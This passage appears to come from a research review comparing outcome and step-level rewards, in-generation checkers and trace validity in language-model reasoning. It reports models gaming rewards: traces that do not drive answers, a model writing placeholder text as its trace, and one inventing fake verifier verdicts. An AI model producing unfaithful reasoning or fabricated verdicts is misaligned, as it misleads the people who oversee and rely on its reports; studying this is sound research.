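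| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The process reward also covers the final answer, since the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally produces it. If the reference for Ana's problem were 12, 17 and 3, a solver that matched all three lines would also have the right answer, and one that matched only the first two would still earn most of the reward. The solver therefore learns from the whole worked solution, rather than from only the final number as in outcome-only training.

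Matching steps to a reference doesn't check whether they are valid. The shelf trace contains 12, 17 and 3, so it would earn full marks. A solver that paid for the pens first (20 − 12 = 8) and then the notebook (8 − 5 = 3) would lose credit for the 8, although its method is valid.

The process-only traces in this experiment were worse in some respects. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of them were valid, compared with 40% for outcome-only training and 56% for the untrained model. They also differed from the reference solutions by an average of 6.5 steps in length, compared with 3.6 for outcome-only training. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which states that process-only training produced more valid traces, closer in length to the reference solutions. The share of steps that earned a reward also fell, from 79% in the untrained model to 64% after process-only training, even though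 training was supposed to raise it.

The mixture with 90% of the weight on steps looks better overall. Its accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with process-only training, but 60% of its traces were valid. The validity rates are rough because they come from only 45 questions, but the difference between 10 valid traces and 27 is probably too large to be chance.

The 10% mixture scored below outcome-only training, although one would expect it to score between outcome-only training and the equal mixture. The paper suggests that the two rewards conflict, but the low score could also be due to chance, since there were no repeated runs to show how much the results vary.

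### Checking what an agent did

Agents leave records that a program can inspect, such as search results, test runs and edited files. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate checker for each of four kinds of task. For questions that require searching several documents, the checker tests whether the evidence the agent cites appears in its sources. The programming checker reruns the agent's own tests on the version of the code they belonged to. The mathematics checker recomputes equations, and the checker for visual problems repeats the agent's image crops.

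Each checker returns a score for the steps it could test, and the reward for a whole attempt is

R = w × outcome + (1 − w) × process

For the first 50 of 500 training updates, *w* is 1. After that, the method draws a random *w* between 0 and 1 for each problem and uses it for all four attempts at that problem.

| Benchmark | 4B, outcome only | 4B with checks | 9B, outcome only | 9B with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
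| HotpotQA (search) | 57.7% | 60.2% | 63.2% | 66.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.0% | 49.6% | 56.6% | 58.5% |
| MATH-Vision (visual mathematics) | 33.2% | 34.5% | 37.0% | 38.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2026 | 52.5% | 55.8% | 56.7% | 58.3% |

Training with the checks gave higher scores in all ten comparisons. The AIME gains amount to at most two problems, while the 2.5-point gain on HotpotQA amounts to about 180 of its 7,405 test questions. The 4-billion-parameter solver also gained 2.5 points on HotpotQA when the team replaced GRPO with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network to estimate how well each attempt is going. The training settings list a single random seed, so the results don't show how much repeated runs would vary. The evaluation measured final answers, not whether the steps were sound.

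Rewarding checked steps helped only when the final answer was rewarded too. Xu and colleagues trained the smaller solver on HotpotQA with a process reward alone, which gave credit for finding the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant. The solver reached 47.3%, barely above the untrained model's 46.8%. A HotpotQA agent can find every relevant passage and still answer wrongly. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, process-only training did best, but there the process reward included the answer as its last step.

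### The results side by side

The table gives one main result for most experiments, and two where the tasks or rewards differed substantially. Each pair of figures gives the result for outcome-only training first, then for training with step rewards.

| Experiment | Solver size | Right answers | Trace quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Kim and colleagues | 8B | 53.4% → 53.6% | Plays its highest-rated move: 72.1% → 97.8% |
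| GSM8K, Kim and colleagues | 0.6B | 76.0% → 76.3% | True equations: 65.8% → 90.5% |
| Logic, Chen and colleagues | 7B | 91.3% → 93.0% | Right answer with sound reasoning: 22.0% → 76.1% |
| MiniF2F, Kim and Yun | 7B | 57.9% → 59.2% | Same as right answers |
| ProofNet, Kim and Yun | 7B | 19.0% → 19.0% | Same as right answers |
| HotpotQA, Xu and colleagues | 4B | 57.7% → 60.2% | Not measured |
| Trial reviews, Pronesti and colleagues | 7B | 81.5% → 87.9% | Ratings more consistent with steps |
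| GSM8K, process only, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* | 0.5B | 53.8% → 63.7% | Valid traces: 40% → 22% |
| GSM8K, 10% process, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* | 0.5B | 53.8% → 49.3% | Not reported |

Larger improvements in traces did not come with larger improvements in final answers. The experiments with the largest measured improvements in traces gained less than two points in answers, and the experiment with the largest gain in answers had worse traces.

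### Why the gains in answers differ so much

Solver size does not seem to fully explain why the gains differ. The largest gain did come from the smallest model, and a small model may be less able to find its own mistakes when told only that its answer is wrong. But the two GSM8K experiments used models of almost the same size and gained 0.3 and 10 points. In chess, step rewards changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.8 points for solvers from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with no clear trend. Xu and colleagues found an average gain of 3.1 points with their smaller solver and 2.3 with their larger one, but this difference is modest, and they trained the larger solver on fewer problems.

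How often the solver succeeds at the start should matter more, because it determines how many groups are tied and so teach GRPO nothing. If each of *n* solutions has a probability *p* of being right, the chance of a tie is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If GRPO samples four solutions to a problem, the chance that all four get the same outcome reward is about 13% when the solver is right half the time and 66% when it is right one time in ten. Step rewards can break these ties. For example, suppose four search agents all give wrong answers, but two earn process scores of 0.8 and two earn 0.2. Outcome-only training treats all four alike. With step rewards, GRPO gives the two with better evidence an advantage of +1 and the other two −1, so training encourages the first two.

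Xu and colleagues point out that step rewards also help when all the answers in a group are right, because training can continue to improve solutions to problems the solver already gets right. In a tied group, the weight on the process reward hardly matters, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The advantages in the example are +1 and −1 whether process scores make up half of the reward or a tenth. The "10%" mixture in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* was therefore almost a full process reward whenever the answers tied. That doesn't explain its poor result, because the mixtures with more process weight also behaved this way in ties and scored higher.

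The rarity of ties helps explain the chess result. The outcome reward was a small neural network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move, so even a poor move earned partial credit and groups rarely tied. Outcome-only training already had detailed feedback on each move, which left less for the step rewards to add. In theorem proving, there should be many groups in which every attempt fails, yet the gains were small. In those groups, Kim and Yun's method gives tactics advantages of only −0.05 or −0.1, compared with more than 2 for a tactic in a rare successful proof.

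The information in the reference steps best explains the two largest gains. Checks on arithmetic, logic and Lean proofs, which use only the problem and the solver's own text, gained 0 to 1.7 points in the table. The two experiments that compared steps with a stored solution gained 6.4 and 10 points with step rewards at full strength. The chess experiment also compared claims with a reference, but its solver had already learned from the engine's analysis during fine-tuning, before the two kinds of training diverged.

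If this explanation is right, the gains are better evidence for the value of worked solutions than for the value of checking steps. A fairer baseline would also receive the reference solutions, for instance through supervised fine-tuning before outcome-only training. Xu and colleagues' experiments can partly test the explanation. On HotpotQA, rewards based on the annotators' passages gave 61.4%, only 1.2 points more than checks that didn't use them. The difference may be small because an agent that knows the relevant passages still has to work out the answer.

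The quality of the baseline is again a problem, as it was with learned judges. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* used the same training settings for every reward, but settings that suit frequent partial credit may not suit a reward that is either 0 or 1. Its outcome-only solver also sampled just five solutions per problem. Chen and colleagues describe their baseline's input inconsistently. In the main text, they say the outcome-only solver received the problem in formal language, but its sample prompt in the appendix contains only prose, while PRoSFI's sample prompt includes a formal version of every premise. If the baseline's sample is typical, the formal premises could explain some of the difference in both answers and soundness.

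Differences in compute distort these comparisons less than they do with learned judges. In the chess experiment, a training step took about 630 seconds with step rewards and 610 without, so giving the outcome-only solver equal time would allow only about 3% more training. These times exclude running Stockfish on every training position beforehand, which only the solver with step rewards needed.

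## Does checking steps while the model works improve its answers?

A checker can also help when the solver isn't being trained. Best-of-*N* uses a checker to choose among finished solutions, and VeryTrace sends a faulty trace back for another try. Both check only after the solver has finished, so it may have built a whole solution on an early mistake. Other systems check the trace while the solver is still writing it.

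Suppose the solver writes "4 × 3 = 14" while working out Ana's change. A program recomputes the product and gets 12. The system stops the solver, deletes anything it wrote after the false equation, and adds a note that the left side is 12 and the right side is 14. The solver then continues from the note and, if all goes well, corrects the cost of the pens before using it in the bill.

### Testing equations as the solver writes them

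Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built this loop for symbolic mathematics. Their program picks out completed equations from prose and splits a chain such as *a* = *b* = *c* into two claims. It skips definitions. It also skips equations such as *x*² + 2*x* + 1 = 0, which set a condition instead of claiming that two expressions are always equal. It tests the rest by replacing the symbols with numbers and comparing the two sides. If it can't evaluate an equation in time, the solver carries on.

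Each check takes 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor while the solver keeps writing on a graphics processor, so checking hardly delays the solver. The system makes at most three corrections per problem. The team tested it on 2,700 problems, running the solver on each problem five times with checks and five times without.

| Solver | Right answers without checks | Right answers with checks | Answers interrupted |
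|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

Interrupting the solver corrected 21 to 51% of the wrong answers in which the program detected a false equation. The total number of wrong answers fell by only 2 to 15%, because the program found a false equation in just 22 to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the solver, and some right answers became wrong. Some of the corrected answers would probably have been right on another attempt anyway, since the solvers' output is partly random. Overall accuracy is the better measure because the solver had the same number of attempts with and without checks.

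The checks mostly helped on problems the solver could already solve some of the time. With Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the gain came from problems that the unchecked solver got right in one, two or three of four other attempts. The program reports that an equation is false but doesn't supply a method, so it can't help much when the solver lacks one.

Some models are also bad at acting on accurate feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to revise short texts until they met requirements such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation. With up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for a small Qwen model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and failing models often repeated an earlier draft. *ReFlect* (2026) reports that two 70-billion-parameter models succeeded in only 5 to 16% of their corrections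 on long reasoning tasks, whatever form the feedback took.

### Checking reasoning that contains no equations

A model solving a maze may describe its moves, reconsider them and backtrack without writing anything that a program can easily parse. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by forking the model. At regular intervals, the system starts a second copy of the model from the same text and asks it for the current state, such as the position in the maze and the number of turns so far. A program checks that state while the original copy keeps working. If the check fails, the system returns the model to the point of the fork and adds the program's feedback. After five unsuccessful corrections, the system gives no answer.

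Forking can introduce errors, but in the maze task only 5 of the about 12,000 states the copies extracted were wrong.

The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. In the "best of four" column, the model chose among four of its own solutions. In the last two columns, the same programs checked either the final answer alone or the steps as well, with up to four attempts. The figures in parentheses show the number of tokens written relative to a single unchecked solution.

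| Task | No checks | Best of four | Answer checks | Step checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 88.5% | 88.6% (4.0×) | 88.8% (1.0×) | 97.9% (1.3×) |
| Reading a map | 74.7% | 74.9% (4.0×) | 74.8% (1.0×) | 85.3% (1.5×) |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 95.0% | 97.4% (4.0×) | 99.5% (1.1×) | 99.5% (0.7×) |
| Largest logic puzzles | 79.2% | 96.8% (3.9×) | 97.4% (1.4×) | 99.5% (1.2×) |
| Writing Lean programs | 56.1% | 56.6% (4.0×) | 64.0% (2.2×) | 76.5% (2.3×) |
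| Writing Lean specifications | 25.4% | 27.0% (4.0×) | 33.3% (2.7×) | 42.3% (2.8×) |

On the maze and map tasks, the answer checks used almost no extra tokens, which means they rarely triggered another attempt. They missed most wrong answers, and the step checks did better because they caught errors that couldn't be detected from the answer. When a program could test the answer completely, as in the task of making 24, checking the steps produced no more right answers than checking the answer but used about a third fewer tokens.

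The paper's best-known result comes from an agent that handles telephone-service problems under a company's written policy. Its success rate rose from 32.2% to 87.7%. Checks based on the policy alone raised it to 42.1%. It reached 71.1% after the team studied the model's attempts at ten training tasks and added rules that the benchmark enforced but the policy left out. The rest of the gain came from having another model predict which actions each request would need. More than 80% of the total gain depended on information that wasn't in the written policy.

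### A checker that also gives advice

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) uses a trained model to check answers to multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages. An example is whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The solver writes one fact or inference at a time, and the checker, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, compares each step with the passages and earlier steps. If the checker finds an error, it returns a diagnosis and guidance, and the solver can retry the step up to three times.

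The trained checker raised average accuracy from 76.7% to 85.6% across five solvers and 3,000 questions from three datasets. When the solvers checked their own steps, average accuracy was 75.2%, slightly lower than with no checks. The trained checker helped most on the hardest dataset, MuSiQue, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 75.6%. Two stronger commercial models gained about three percentage points each, but they were tested on only 300 questions.

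Much of the benefit came from the guidance.

| Solver | No checks | Diagnosis only | Guidance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 81.9% | 85.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 77.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6% | 84.3% | 85.9% | 86.3% |

The checker's guidance can include reasoning that the solver would otherwise have to do itself. In a training example about the two directors, the solver had established that one was from Germany and the other from America, but then repeated the first fact. The checker was trained to respond by telling the solver to compare the two countries, which was the only step left. All five solvers scored 84 to 86% with the checker's help, compared with 67 to 81% without it. Kwon and colleagues take this as evidence that the gain comes from external verification, but it could also mean that the checker was doing much of the planning.

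The checker had learned from examples that a 120-billion-parameter teacher model prepared using the same three datasets, so a fairer comparison would include a solver fine-tuned on those examples. A checker trained with a 20-billion-parameter teacher still helped, but less. On 300 questions, Qwen3 8B scored 83.7% without checks, 86.7% with the weaker teacher's checker and 89.0% with the stronger teacher's.

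### How false alarms lower accuracy

A checker that rejects good steps can make a solver worse. Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 problems right without help. The checker flags 60% of the 20 wrong solutions, and the solver fixes half of those 12, which adds 6 right answers. The checker also flags 20% of the 80 right solutions. If the solver changes half of those 16 to wrong answers, it loses 8 right answers, and accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

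The same checker would do more harm to a better solver. If 90 of 100 solutions were right at first, checking would add only 3 correct solutions and lose 9, so accuracy would fall to 84%.

Even rare false alarms on single steps add up over a long solution, as they do with PRMs, so a checker can end up rejecting 20% of right solutions. Some learned judges are much stricter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test in which one mathematics reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In the example with 80 right solutions, those rates would reduce accuracy to about 74%.

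Bhat and colleagues analyze false alarms with a model in which a trace is either sound or broken after each step. Let *s* be the chance that a sound trace breaks at the next step, and *r* the chance that a broken one recovers. Over a long solution, the trace is sound for a share of the time equal to

r / (r + s)

Suppose that at each step an unchecked solver has a 2% chance of breaking a sound trace (*s* = 0.02) and a 10% chance of recovering a broken one (*r* = 0.10). In the long run, its trace is sound *r*/(*r* + *s*) = 83% of the time. If a checker detects 60% of broken traces and the solver repairs half of those, the chance of recovery rises to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, since undetected breaks still recover at the original 10% rate. If half of all false alarms break a sound trace, the result also depends on how common false alarms are.

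| False alarms per sound step | Chance of breaking (*s*) | Share of time sound |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0.020 | 83% |
| 0% | 0.020 | 94% |
| 5% | 0.044 | 89% |
| 10% | 0.068 | 83% |
| 20% | 0.116 | 75% |

A false-alarm rate of 10% cancels the entire benefit of checking. The paper suggests milder feedback when false alarms are likely, such as asking the solver to consider a suggestion if appropriate. The solver can then dismiss a false alarm and lose only a little time.

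Real systems show signs of the problem. An equation such as √(*x*²) = *x* is true when *x* is positive, but a program that also tries negative numbers will reject it. In the symbolic mathematics experiment, the program flagged 53 to 55% of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 37.6% of the unchecked answers were wrong. At least 15% of the answers were therefore right but would still have triggered an interruption. Some of these must have contained real errors that the solver later fixed or that didn't affect the answer, and Elimelech and colleagues don't report how many were false alarms. Accuracy among flagged answers still rose by 10.2 percentage points, so the interruptions corrected more answers than they spoiled.

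Strict checking can prevent agents from doing useful work. On a safety benchmark, the strictest version of interwhen raised the agent's safety score from 48.8% to 72.3%, but the agent's helpfulness score on tasks it could have completed safely fell from 98.2% to 89.3%.

### When a cheap check should decide

A system can limit these errors by calling a better checker when the fast one is unsure. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a system with a fast checker that scores each step or solution from 0 to 1, and a second checker that takes more resources and that they assume is always right. The system can accept the step or solution, reject it, or ask the second checker.

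Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that 70% of steps with a score of 0.7 are right. Suppose also that the penalty is 1 for using the resource-intensive checker, 10 for accepting a wrong step, and 4 for rejecting a right one. The table gives the expected penalty for each choice.

| Score | Accept | Reject | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1 | Ask |
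| 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 1 | Reject |

The best rule here is to accept steps that score above 0.9, reject those below 0.25 and ask about those in between. The paper proves that, for a calibrated check, some rule with two thresholds is always optimal. But a calibrated check is useful only if it also gives many scores near 0 or 1. If half of all steps are right and the check scores every step 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated, but the system has to ask every time.

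Nobody knows in advance how reliable the scores are, so the method adjusts its thresholds as it works. It occasionally sends a confident decision to the resource-intensive checker, because otherwise the bad steps it accepts would go undetected. This controls the error rates on average, but they may still be high for a particular kind of problem.

On small Sudoku puzzles, where one wrong digit usually ruins the solution, the lightweight check alone gave 33.6% accuracy. Running the compute-intensive checker on every digit gave 44.2% and took 5.32 calls per puzzle. The combined method reached 43.1% with 2.87 calls. It reduced calls by a smaller proportion on the hardest MATH problems, where the lightweight check's scores were less decisive. There it reached 60% with 2 calls per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 calls for always using the compute-intensive checker.

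### Is it the check or the extra computation?

Interrupting a solver gives it information about an error, but also makes it write more and reconsider its work. Three controls would help separate these effects. An equal-token control gives the unchecked solver the same number of tokens for longer reasoning or extra attempts. A random-interruption control has the solver redo steps that no checker has tested. A majority-vote control uses the extra tokens to produce more solutions and takes the most common answer.

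| System | Equal tokens | Random interruptions | Majority vote | Closest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation checks | No | No | No | Flagged and unflagged answers compared separately |
| interwhen | Roughly, on the Lean tasks | No | No | Same programs check only the final answer |
| SAFE | No | No | No | Solver checks its own steps |

The equation checks increased token use by only 6 to 7%, far too little for a second attempt at each problem or a vote among several attempts. Accuracy hardly changed on unflagged answers, so the gain comes from the interruptions. But the solver might have found many of the mistakes even if the system had told it to redo the line without reporting that the two sides differed.

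Earlier evidence suggests that it matters where a model is interrupted. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), models restarted their reasoning either from a known mistake or from a random step. Both improved accuracy, but random restarts helped considerably less. However, *Moving the Mean Toward the Known Good, Not Beyond It* (2026) found no significant difference between verifier feedback and an interruption without a verdict. Its task was an open-ended search for better programs, which is quite different from repairing a derivation. The model also began to imitate the verifier, inventing an average of 16 verdicts per session, compared with about three real ones.

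For interwhen, the Lean tasks come closest to a comparison at equal token use. Checking steps raised accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points over checking only finished answers, while using 3 to 5% more tokens. However, the step checks also gave the solver compiler errors and advice on Lean's syntax, while the other method only started again, so some of the gain may come from that information rather than from checking early.

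In SAFE's self-checking control, extra model calls lowered average accuracy, which shows that they don't help by themselves. The control doesn't separate the effect of checking from the effect of the trained checker's added knowledge.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) directly compared voting with a verifier that either certifies an answer or declines to. The verifier wrote about 44,800 tokens per problem, enough for eight ordinary solutions. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers it certified were right (87.6%), compared with 29 of 35 (82.9%) for a vote among eight solutions. That difference is less than two problems in 35. If the tokens the verifier read are also counted, the total is enough for 19 solutions.

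When a program can reliably check the final answer, sampling more solutions may be enough. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on planning, graph coloring and making 24 from four numbers. Sampling new solutions until a sound verifier accepted one worked about as well as giving the model detailed feedback on its errors. Taking a majority vote among 15 solutions didn't help. But in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), where models proposed patterns to explain games, three of four models scored higher on average with full feedback than with independent proposals, using about the same number of tokens.

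## Can invalid steps lead to right answers?

Training a model to write valid steps makes most sense if valid steps help it reach right answers. Some earlier results suggest that the two are only weakly related. DeepMind's raters found wrong steps in solutions with right answers, and outcome-only training on chess and GSM8K improved the answers while making them less consistent with the traces. Since 2025, several teams have tested the relationship more directly by training models on invalid traces to see whether their answers get worse. They used tasks where a program can check whether a trace is valid.

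### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a maze of 30 × 30 cells, using traces from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest sum of its distance from the start and its estimated distance from the goal. The trace records each cell that A* adds to the list or finishes exploring. To check a trace, a program replays these operations. It rejects the trace if, for example, the search enters a wall or finds a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

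The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random values, so they could learn about mazes only from the 500,000 training examples. Some models learned from the correct trace for each maze. Others learned from swapped traces, where each maze kept its correct path but had a different maze's trace. The table shows how often the models found a path through new mazes of four types.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Uniform mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
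|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Uniform | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Uniform | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

Models trained on uniform mazes did about as well with swapped traces as with correct ones, and far better than with no traces. When the training mazes had random walls, swapped traces worked better than correct ones on every type of maze, and a second training run gave the same ordering. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they had to solve.

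Part of the advantage may be that correct traces are harder to write. About 31% of the traces from the random-walls model trained on correct traces were malformed, compared with 4% from the model trained on swapped traces, and a model that goes wrong partway through a long trace may never output the path. The team also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy was high when the traces were all correct or all swapped and lower when they were mixed, which suggests that a consistent pattern matters more than what the trace means.

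Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones before a right answer. In a separate test, 88% of the right paths came with a valid trace when the mazes needed searches as long as those in training, but 52% did for the longest searches, which went beyond the training range.

Outcome-only training with GRPO can widen the gap between answer accuracy and trace validity. It raised the random-walls model's accuracy on its own type of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of right paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. New right answers with invalid traces explain only part of that drop, because the share of all mazes with both a right path and a valid trace also fell, from about 46% to 39%. After the same training, about 98% of the uniform-maze model's right paths still had valid traces.

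### Wrong facts before right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar experiment on question answering with pretrained language models. In one example, a passage lists a man's employers and dates, and the question asks where else he worked while he was at a certain university. A correct trace names the relation between the two periods, such as "during", and quotes the fact that answers the question, while an incorrect trace gets both wrong. Every training example ended with the right answer, even when its trace was incorrect.

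The table shows the share of right answers after fine-tuning on three datasets.

| Dataset | Model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping dates) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
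| bAbI (short stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Models trained on incorrect traces did better than those trained on correct traces in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three. Models trained without traces did better than those trained on correct traces in four. This is partly evidence that these questions don't need a trace, since the answer is already in the passage. Traces made a large difference only for Qwen on MARCO, where incorrect ones provided about three-quarters of the gain.

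Correct steps often came before wrong answers. In the paper's headline result, correct traces led to right answers on only 28% of test problems. Some of its more detailed rates are hard to interpret. For the Llama model, it reports correct traces before wrong answers in up to 51.8% of CoTemp cases. That can't be a share of all the questions, because the model named the right relation for only 39.1% of them. The accuracy figures give a safer estimate. The model quoted the right fact for 79.4% of the questions and answered 39.6% correctly, so on at least 39.8% it quoted the right fact but answered wrongly. Some of those answers were partly right, because a question could have several correct employers.

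Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the structure of the traces and ignored their content. Correct and incorrect traces had the same layout, and the answer that followed was always right, so a model could learn to produce the layout and the right answer without connecting them.

### Word problems that a program can check

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used problems that need up to 23 dependent operations, whereas finding a fact in a passage takes one or two steps. Their benchmark, iGSM, generates school-style word problems along with a record of which quantities each calculation needs. In one example, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how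 many organs a salt marsh has.

All the arithmetic wraps around at 23, so the result is always between 0 and 22. A correct trace finds 3 + 18 = 21 manatees per marsh, and therefore 21 glands per manatee. It then gets 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee and 21 × 16 = 14 organs per marsh. Once a program has parsed a trace, it makes four checks:

- Each step uses only names that the trace has already defined.
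- Each quantity is calculated from exactly the inputs that the problem requires.
- Every equation is true.
- The last step defines the quantity in the question.

The check on inputs would catch the error in Ana's shelf trace. If a model added the 18 ilea to the 21 manatees per marsh instead of the 21 glands, the sum would still be 16, but the program would reject the step. But the program doesn't check whether a step combines its inputs correctly, so a trace can pass and still give a wrong answer.

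The team trained models with 124 million parameters on only valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, and tested them on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Right answers that had an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

On familiar problems, a right answer nearly always came with a valid trace, but on problems with 23 operations, almost a third of right answers had an invalid one. Training for twice as long hardly changed this. Two runs of the same recipe differed by about ten percentage points in accuracy on these problems, but in both runs 68% of right answers had a valid trace.

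The 31.6% corresponds to 750 solutions, which failed for different reasons. In 352 of them, the program couldn't parse the trace, for example when the model wrote a capital letter where it had defined a lowercase one. None failed because of false arithmetic. Another 384 passed every test of the trace alone and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. These make up 16% of the right answers at 23 operations, which is a better measure than 31.6% of how often a right answer comes with a plausible trace but a wrong method.

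Almost all of those 384 used the wrong input somewhere. In 234, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or gave the same result. In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Zeros are common in iGSM because any product with a zero in it is zero, and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. Invalid steps therefore lead to right answers by luck more often here than in ordinary arithmetic, and the rate of invalid traces may not carry over to other kinds of problem.

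### What the iGSM models gained from bad traces

The team then trained models on damaged traces. Some traces came from a different problem, and others began with a single block of scrambled tokens but were otherwise intact. None of these models wrote a trace that passed the checks.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
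| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Traces from other problems seem to have contributed nothing. The model trained on them scored 81.7%, while the model with no traces scored 87.6%. Nearly half of the problems in that column need four operations or fewer, and both models could solve almost all of those without useful written steps. As the problems got longer, the accuracy of the model trained on other problems' traces fell to between 16% and 18%, close to the 15% from always answering 0.

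Scrambling the first 10% of sentences barely reduced accuracy, even on problems harder than those in training. Rounding up to whole sentences raised the share of scrambled tokens to about 21%. The model could probably recover the lost information, because the first sentences usually copy numbers from the problem and the scrambled block still contained the names and values. A trace with one unreadable block counts as invalid, but if the rest is sound, it still contains most of the calculation. With 30% scrambled, accuracy on 15-operation problems fell to 74.9%, still three times the accuracy without traces, so the model clearly benefited from traces that a checker would reject.

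### Does the model use what it writes?

Comparing models trained with and without traces shows whether traces help overall. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) propose two measures for individual traces.

Causal importance tests whether the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after *k* tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability *p*ₖ that it gives its original answer. They compare this with *p*_T, the probability after the full trace of *T* tokens:

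causal importance = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution has two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. Suppose a model gives Ana's answer, 3, a probability of 0.9 after the full trace. If the probability is already 0.9 before the trace begins and stays there, every term is 0, and the answer was settled before the first step. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and then jumps to 0.9, the terms in the first half are about 0.37 (using natural logarithms), and the causal importance is about 0.18.

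Sufficiency tests whether another reader could get the answer from the trace. The researchers remove the stated answer from the trace and ask a second model to follow the steps, once with the question and once without. Sufficiency is 1 if the second model reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues used outcome-only GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 puzzles and exercises, such as rotating a matrix or counting letters. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. A small Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions, as its trace.

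The likely reason is that the model didn't need a trace for many of the tasks. The team also trained the same model to answer without one. On tasks where both measures had ended up below 0.15, answering directly was about five points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, training with a trace gave an 18-point advantage. Hard mathematics problems were in this second group. As accuracy on them rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

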